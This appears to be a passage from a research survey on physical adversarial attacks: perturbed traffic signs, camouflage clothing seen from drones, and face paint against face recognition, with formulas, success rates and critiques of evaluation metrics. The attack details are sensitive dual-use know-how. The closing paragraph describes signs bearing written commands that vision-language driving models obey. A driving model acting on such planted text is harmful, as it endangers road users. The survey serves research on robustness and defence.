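Wang, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*, tried to build the perturbation itself from more durable features. They distinguished robust features, which still predict the right label after noise is added, from features that help a classifier but are easily destroyed. On a picture of a black swan, the classifier relied on the texture of the feathers. After they added noise, it relied on the neck, head and beak, as it did in photographs of the print.

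Their attack first looks for robust features of the target class. It starts from the internal representation of a real picture of that class and adjusts it until three classifiers recognise the rebuilt picture despite added noise. It then blends these features into the original image $x$:

$$x' = m \circ D(\alpha \circ f_t + f_c') + (1 - m) \circ x.$$

Here $f_t$ contains the target's features and $f_c'$ those of the original, weakened where the classifiers rely on them most. $D$ turns features back into a picture, $\alpha$ sets how strongly each target feature enters the blend, and $\circ$ multiplies element by element. The mask $m$ decides where the blend replaces the original. The optimiser adjusts $\alpha$ and $m$ to lower the sum of

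$$L_{adv} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(w_1 L_i(x', y_t) - w_2 L_i(x', y)\big), \qquad L_{cog} = w_3 \|m\|_1 + w_4 \, TV(m) - w_5 \, \text{SSIM}(x', x).$$

The first loss pushes all $N$ classifiers towards the target label $y_t$ and away from the correct label $y$. The second keeps the mask small and smooth and the picture similar to the original. The only simulated disturbance is the bounded noise in the first stage, with no rotations or changes of distance.

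The researchers printed 100 altered images at 10 by 10 centimetres and photographed them from 10 centimetres away. These are the targeted success rates for some of the classifiers:

| Classifier | Image files | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, used in the attack | 100% | 87% |
| VGG-16, used in the attack | 99% | 92% |
| VGG-19 | 96% | 67% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 65% | 60% |
| ResNet-101 | 59% | 38% |
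| Wide ResNet-101 | 43% | 39% |

Increasing the viewing distance from 10 to 20 centimetres lowered the average success rate from 83% to 74% on the classifiers used in the attack and from 44% to 38% on the others. At an angle of 45°, the average on the others was 22%. The features therefore survived printing fairly well, even though the optimisation never simulated a change of viewpoint. But a 10-centimetre print seen from 20 centimetres looks as large as a 75-centimetre sign seen from 1.5 metres, so this was a very easy test of distance.

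Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people can see robust features too. If a picture gains part of another animal's head, the classifier's new label is no longer completely wrong, as with the stop sign that looked partly like a ball. The mask and the SSIM term limit how much of the feature remains. The researchers judge the result with SSIM and LPIPS, and report better scores than the attacks they compared it with. Because the optimiser was designed to raise SSIM, a good SSIM score is weak evidence that people would notice the changes less.

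### Clothing seen from a drone

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, designed patterned clothing that makes detectors miss a person filmed from the air. A body bends and turns, so a pattern has to work on a changing shape as well as from changing viewpoints. Their objective is

$$L = L_{det} + \lambda (L_{colour} + L_{pattern}).$$

$L_{det}$ is the largest overlap between the person's true position and any box that the detector labels "person" with enough confidence. If two such boxes have overlaps of 0.8 and 0.3, the loss is 0.8. $L_{colour}$ measures the distance from the texture's colours to the nearest ones in a set of standard camouflage colours, and $L_{pattern}$ keeps the local variation near a chosen level at several scales.

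During training, they rendered a 3D body from every side, at elevations of 2° to 18° and in four sizes, the largest 1.5 times the smallest. A separate network estimated the light in each background picture so they could light the body to match. Varying the size raised the success rate on Faster R-CNN in software from 59.0% to 93.0%. The same pattern hid the person from YOLOv3 in only 40.3% of cases.

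For the physical test, they printed the pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed one wearer from a drone while posture, angle and distance changed. They plot the share of frames in which each of five detectors missed the person and conclude that the pattern remained effective. Their formula counts every such frame as a success, including those in which the detector would have missed the same person in ordinary clothes.

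Yan and colleagues claim in their abstract that the method reduces "human detection rates", which could mean detection by people or detection of people. Their experiments support only the second meaning. They report no test with human observers, and their evidence of naturalness is a colour-similarity score, which was 75.3% with the two appearance losses and 64.2% without them.

### What each measure compares

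SSIM, LPIPS and pixel differences compare the altered picture with the original. This suits an attack meant to be imperceptible, but it counts natural damage as an error. AdvWT's signs had an average SSIM of 0.78 on the first set and 0.75 on the second, and a naturally weathered sign might score no better.

An SSIM score can depend more on the area it is averaged over than on how much the image was changed. In tests by Ji and colleagues, the bold patch designed by Brown's team scored 0.959, better than the 0.929 of their own colour-matched ring. The patch covered only 24 by 24 pixels of a 128 by 128 picture, or 3.5%, so even if SSIM were zero inside the patch, the average over the whole picture would be about 0.965. Dutta and Zhang measured SSIM only inside the patch and reported 0.01 for the same kind of patch.

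The ranking of attacks can also depend on the score used. Ji and colleagues compared a shadow with a norm-bounded change to the whole sign. The shadow had the better SSIM, at 0.818 against 0.783, but almost twice the average pixel error, at 19.1 against 10.4. A shadow darkens a large area but leaves its structure mostly intact, so it barely lowers SSIM.

Another score, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares a set of altered pictures with a set of natural ones, using the statistics of features that a neural network extracts from each. A lower value means the sets are more alike. When Irshad and colleagues measured FID against real damaged signs, AdvWT scored 25.5 and an attack that only changes colours scored 37.0. FID comes closer to measuring whether the damage looks natural, but it describes the set as a whole and can hide a few signs that look absurd.

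Realism ratings and detection tests both measure human judgments directly. A realism rating measures whether a person who examines the change would accept it as realistic, while a detection test like the one for IAP measures whether people can find the change at all. Neither shows whether a driver attending to other things would notice it.

### Do automatic scores agree with people?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, aimed to replace case-by-case judgements of naturalness with a common test. They collected naturalness ratings for pictures of patterned cars and recorded where people looked. Of the 48 attack papers they surveyed in *Supplementary Materials for Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World*, 20 claimed that their attack was natural or stealthy, but the survey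 lists no evaluation of that claim for 13 of the 20.

The pictures came from the driving simulator CARLA and showed clean cars, cars with ordinary painted images, and cars with patterns from five attacks. Li and colleagues varied the background, angle and distance and showed the cars by day and at night. They found that most of the attacks still looked unnatural.

To check an automatic score against the ratings, they used Spearman's rank correlation,

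$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_n d_n^2}{N(N^2 - 1)},$$

where $d_n$ is the difference between picture $n$'s rank in the human ratings and its rank in the automatic score, and $N$ is the number of pictures. A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and −1 that they are reversed.

A score can do well on each attack separately and still rank the attacks wrongly. Take two pictures from each of two attacks:

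| Picture | People's rating | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A, first | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Attack A, second | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Attack B, first | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Attack B, second | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Within each attack the order is perfect, so $\rho$ is 1. Over all four pictures every rank is off by 2, so $\rho$ is −0.6. A researcher who relied on this score would choose the attack that people found less natural.

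Li and colleagues found a real case of this with MANIQA, an existing measure of image quality. It ranked the images from one attack well but rated that attack as far more natural than people did. This one example doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

Their own network, Dual Prior Alignment, learns from the spread of people's ratings as well as the average, and is also rewarded in training for relying on the parts of the picture that people looked at. To test it on unfamiliar attacks, they trained it on six of the seven groups of pictures, tested it on the seventh, and repeated this for each group. They report that it kept the groups in roughly the right order. Automatic scores can therefore match human judgement to some extent when trained on it, at least for simulated cars. Because the network learned only from vehicles, these results don't show whether it could judge rust on a sign.

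### Observers at a distance

For the attack to work, a car's camera has to misread the sign from far away, while a pedestrian may look at the same damage from 2 metres. A similarity score computed from one picture doesn't properly test either view.

Li and colleagues came closest to testing observers at realistic distances. They showed each picture for 2.5 seconds, with the car at a simulated distance of 5, 8 or 10 metres, and found that distance significantly affected the ratings. A driver would often have less time, since a car at 50 km/h covers the last 10 metres in 0.7 seconds. AdvWT's raters had unlimited time to study each picture, at 256 by 256 pixels and with no simulated distance. The studies of edge patches, robust features and drone-filmed clothing had no observers.

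None of these five projects tested people with video or with a physical object in front of them. Yan and colleagues could have shown people their drone video and timed how quickly each viewer spotted the wearer.

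## Commercial traffic-sign recognition: what the attacks achieve on deployed systems

Most tests so far used models that the researchers chose and could examine. In cars on sale today, the maker keeps the sign-recognition network and its settings secret, and the driver sees only what the system displays. An attacker therefore has to work with a substitute model, and even a pattern that makes the car's system misread a sign in some camera frames may not change the display.

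### One car on a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman reported what they believed was the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. They printed speed-limit signs with patterns meant to make a car read a different limit.

They used EOT with new random changes of angle, size and brightness at every step. Because a speed-limit sign has few colours, they also penalised any colour in the perturbation:

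$$L_{gs} = \frac{1}{2HW}\big(\|\varepsilon_R - \varepsilon_G\|_2 + \|\varepsilon_R - \varepsilon_B\|_2\big).$$

Here $\varepsilon_R$, $\varepsilon_G$ and $\varepsilon_B$ are the red, green and blue parts of the perturbation, and $H$ and $W$ are its height and width in pixels. The penalty is zero when all three parts are equal, which makes every change a shade of grey. A limit on the $L_2$ norm alone would not favour grey changes. Morgulis and colleagues thought the grey patterns might pass for wear or sun damage, but they judged this by eye.

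The researchers expected fewer than 5% of their signs to work on a car's unknown system, and printing hundreds of full-size signs was impractical. So they displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television and photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away, at up to 45° to the side. They then classified the photographs with a network they had not used to make the patterns. About 100 candidates misled this network in over 90% of the positions from which it classified the clean sign correctly. The researchers picked a smaller set of these by hand and printed it.

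The researchers drove a car past the printed signs for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the signs misled the car, and did so on almost every lap. The researchers counted an attack as a success if the car displayed the wrong speed limit they had chosen, or if its recognition system froze for about a minute, which they had not expected. They counted an ignored sign as a failure, although that result would satisfy an attacker who wanted to hide the sign.

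The 40% rate applies to signs that had already passed a demanding test on another network, so the rate for unselected signs would probably have been much lower. The experiment showed that a printed pattern could mislead a production car in normal driving, but it tested only one car, so we can't tell from it how common the problem was.

### Thirty combinations and two successes

Five years later, Wang, Xie and colleagues reported the first large-scale measurement of these attacks on commercial systems in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (preprint September 2024, published at a security conference in February 2025). They tested four undisclosed car models from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold there in 2023, whereas earlier tests of this kind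 covered at most 3.8% or did not identify the car.

The researchers tested only hiding attacks, in which stickers on a real sign make the system miss it. They attacked stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, using the three published methods that had already transferred between academic models in physical tests: RP2 and two later attacks, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They first checked their copies of these attacks by running them under the conditions of the original papers.

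| Attack | Success in the original paper | Success when reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% |

Faulty copies are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars. Wang and colleagues tested 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and car, with three drives for each at about 5 mph in sunshine. The attack hid the sign on every drive in two combinations and never in the other 28.

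The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar models in the original papers. Some attacks succeeded completely against certain functions, but they did not generally work on other cars or other types of sign. One of the combinations that worked used an attack whose transfer rate in the original paper was below 20%. Published success rates on academic models, whether high or low, were therefore a poor guide to whether an attack would work on a particular car.

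Three drives are too few to measure how reliable any one combination is. An attack that works half the time will fail on all three drives in one case out of eight, which could explain a few of the 28 failures but not most of them.

The low speed is a more serious limitation. A car takes about 9 seconds to cover 20 metres at 5 mph and about 1.5 seconds at 30 mph, so these cameras had more time to detect the sign than they would in ordinary traffic.

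### Signs that the car remembers

When Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the failures, they found that many of these systems remember signs, which they call spatial memorisation. Once a system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the driver no longer needs to react to it, for example because the car has passed it. Ordinary object tracking also carries a detection from one frame to the next, but usually for less than 3 seconds. With spatial memorisation, the system keeps the sign in memory however long the car takes to reach it.

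A hiding attack then has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect and store the sign. An appearing attack, which makes the system report a sign that isn't there, has to succeed only once. Suppose there are $m$ such moments and the attack succeeds at moment $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. Its chances over the whole approach are

$$P_{hide} = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i, \qquad P_{appear} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m} (1 - p_i).$$

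The table works this out for approaches with 5 and 20 moments.

| Success at each moment | Sign hidden, 5 moments | Sign hidden, 20 moments | False sign appears, 5 moments | False sign appears, 20 moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 41.0% | 87.8% |
| 50% | 3.1% | under 0.1% | 96.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 12.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

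With five moments and 50% success at each, the chances of hiding a sign and of making a false one appear differ by 93.8 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also report a gap of up to 93.8 points. With 20 moments, an attacker must succeed 99.5% of the time at each moment to have a 90% chance of hiding the sign, but only about 11% of the time to have a 90% chance of making a false sign appear.

Hiding can never be the easier task at the same success rate per moment, because an attack that succeeds at every moment also succeeds at least once. But the size of the gap depends on the assumption that moments are independent. Neighbouring frames look almost alike, so an attack that works in one will usually work in the next. In the extreme case, a pattern with a 50% success rate works either throughout the approach or not at all, so its chance of succeeding at every moment and its chance of succeeding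 at least once are both 50%. On a real road, the gap is probably between zero and the gap calculated under independence.

Memorisation can't fully explain the failures, because every attack also failed on the one car of the four that showed no memorisation. The patterns may not have transferred to that car's network. A test that records only the car's display can't distinguish memorisation from failed transfer.

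### Rescoring earlier attacks

The researchers built the every-moment and any-moment rules into new system-level success metrics and used these metrics to rescore earlier attacks. Some attacks that had scored about 50% to 90% under the old metrics fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access. The researchers also rescored individual design features, and some that had seemed to raise the success rate by more than 20 percentage points raised it by only about 1 point at the system level.

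The formula for hiding multiplies the success rates at each moment, so a large improvement in those rates can add little to the chance of hiding the sign throughout the approach. If a new feature raises the success rate at each of five moments from 20% to 40%, that chance rises from 0.03% to 1.0%.

Earlier researchers had mostly counted frames or assumed that a car would take a majority vote. The same video can count as a successful attack under one rule and a failed attack under another. For example, two attacks might each be filmed for ten frames, with one hiding a real sign in every frame except the fifth and the other making a false sign appear only in the fifth.

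| Rule | Hiding attack, nine frames of ten | Appearing attack, one frame of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Share of successful frames | 90% | 10% |
| Majority vote | succeeds | fails |
| Longest unbroken run | 5 frames | 1 frame |
| Memorisation after one detection | fails | succeeds |

Even ShapeShifter would have failed on one of its three drives under the strictest rule, because the detector recognised an altered stop sign in a single frame.

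*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tests driving systems built on vision-language models, which process camera images and text together. It samples 8 to 12 frames per approach at half-second intervals and measures persistence by the longest unbroken run of successes. The study suggests that filtering over time might remove intermittent successes. Such filtering would work against the single false detection in the table only if it acted before the system stored the sign.

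*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) also criticises the usual metrics, because they count objects separately even though a car that misses just one pedestrian is dangerous. The paper proposes counting whole images instead. This reflects the real risk more closely, but it still leaves out the information the car retains from earlier images.

### Making a false sign appear

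If hiding is the harder task, appearing attacks should do better on commercial cars, and a later study supports this. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested false signs on the systems of two leading car brands. Two of the researchers had worked on the commercial measurement. The team used two types of sign in different positions, made ten drives for each scenario, and cleared the system's memory between drives so that a stored sign could not count again. The attack succeeded in 97% of cases.

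DiffSign uses a text-to-image model to design a pattern that looks like an advertising logo or graffiti but that a detector classifies as a traffic sign. It crops the picture to the main object because the model would otherwise spread the adversarial detail over the background. It also uses CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, to guide the design and suppress features of the real sign.

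Those features matter because a picture that still contains the word "STOP" is an unofficial stop sign, so a car that recognises it as a stop sign has made no error. In a survey by Ma and colleagues, 68% of participants recognised the images from an earlier text-to-image attack as ordinary traffic signs.

DiffSign's success rate in physical tests averaged 83.3% across a range of distances, angles and lighting conditions. That is about 3.6 times the rate for the earlier text-to-image attack and 4.9 times the rate for SIB.

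The contrast between 97% and 6.67% fits the memorisation account, but other differences could also contribute to it. The two studies used different patterns, and the newer method also transferred better between academic models. An appearing attack has an advantage even in a single frame, because the attacker designs the whole object and doesn't have to suppress the shape, colour and lettering of a real sign.

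### A shift that stops short of the threshold

An attack can also push a model strongly in the direction the attacker wants without changing its decision. Face recognition is one example. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the system compares two lists by their cosine similarity, the formula Liu and colleagues applied to the gradients of car detectors. The system declares a match only when the similarity reaches a threshold.

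In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) looked for face paint that lowers this similarity, to help people avoid surveillance. They used only stripes and chevrons and optimised only the colours, width and angle, so that a person could paint a pattern in 5 to 10 minutes. They first used an image generator to add the patterns to existing photographs of faces, then painted 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs, including unpainted controls, in five poses and at two distances. The table gives the average accuracy of ten face-recognition networks, so lower means a stronger attack.

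| Pattern | Generated images | Painted faces |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Optimised stripes, limited colours | 69.3% | 82.8% |
| Optimised chevrons, any colours | 26.2% | 80.2% |

Without paint, the networks were 99.5% accurate on the volunteers. The simulation ranked the three patterns correctly but greatly overestimated the effect of the chevrons. It also overestimated the effect of the random pattern, so some of the difference between the simulated and real effects is not due to the optimisation.

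Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that the paint moved the typical similarity score well towards the threshold but often not past it. For example, if the threshold is 0.30 and the paint lowers the similarity by 0.35, two photographs of the same person that would otherwise score 0.75 score 0.40 and still match. A harder pair that would otherwise score 0.60 falls to 0.25 and no longer matches. The volunteers' photographs were easier to match because the researchers took all the pictures of each person on the same day, in consistent light and at high quality.

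Several volunteers reported that they couldn't unlock their phones while wearing a pattern. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phones use a stricter threshold, so a smaller drop in similarity is enough to stop them unlocking. The reports are anecdotal but fit this explanation. On faces painted with the chevrons, accuracy also varied widely between networks, from 48.7% for one version of FaceNet to 97.2% for a small IResNet.

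Sign detectors also have a confidence threshold, so a sticker that lowers the confidence for "stop sign" from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't hide the sign if the system reports every sign above 0.50. In a car that memorises signs, the confidence would have to stay below the threshold for the whole approach. Some of the 28 failed combinations may have lowered the confidence, but not enough. The cars don't display their confidence, so the measurement could not show how close any attack came to succeeding.

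### How wide a range of conditions

Researchers sometimes base broad claims on much narrower physical tests. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for testing only a few scenarios and claim that their own patch, AdvAD, remains effective under diverse real-world conditions. They optimised the patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, adjusting the weight of each detector during training. The changes they simulated were horizontal flips, small rotations, slight colour changes and random crops at different scales.

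The measured evidence for AdvAD comes from image files. On the MS-COCO collection of photographs, the mean average precision over three detectors was 54.2% with a plain grey patch, 32.1% with the best earlier patch and 28.3% with AdvAD. The grey patch covers the same part of the object, so AdvAD does more than block the view. AdvAD also had the lowest average on a second collection, PASCAL VOC, although an older patch was slightly more effective there against YOLOv5.

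For the physical tests, Zhu and colleagues printed patches and photographed them indoors and outdoors, on vehicles and near people. They present example pictures and report "high attack success rates", but they don't give a rate, the number of photographs, or the distances, angles and light levels. The pictures show that the patch can work after printing, but not the range of conditions in which it works. None of the tests involved a commercial car.

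Vision-language driving models can also be attacked with printed signs bearing readable instructions. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used such signs against a small robotic vehicle, with a success rate of over 87%. The model reads the words and treats them as a command, so the attacker doesn't need a perturbation that people fail to notice.
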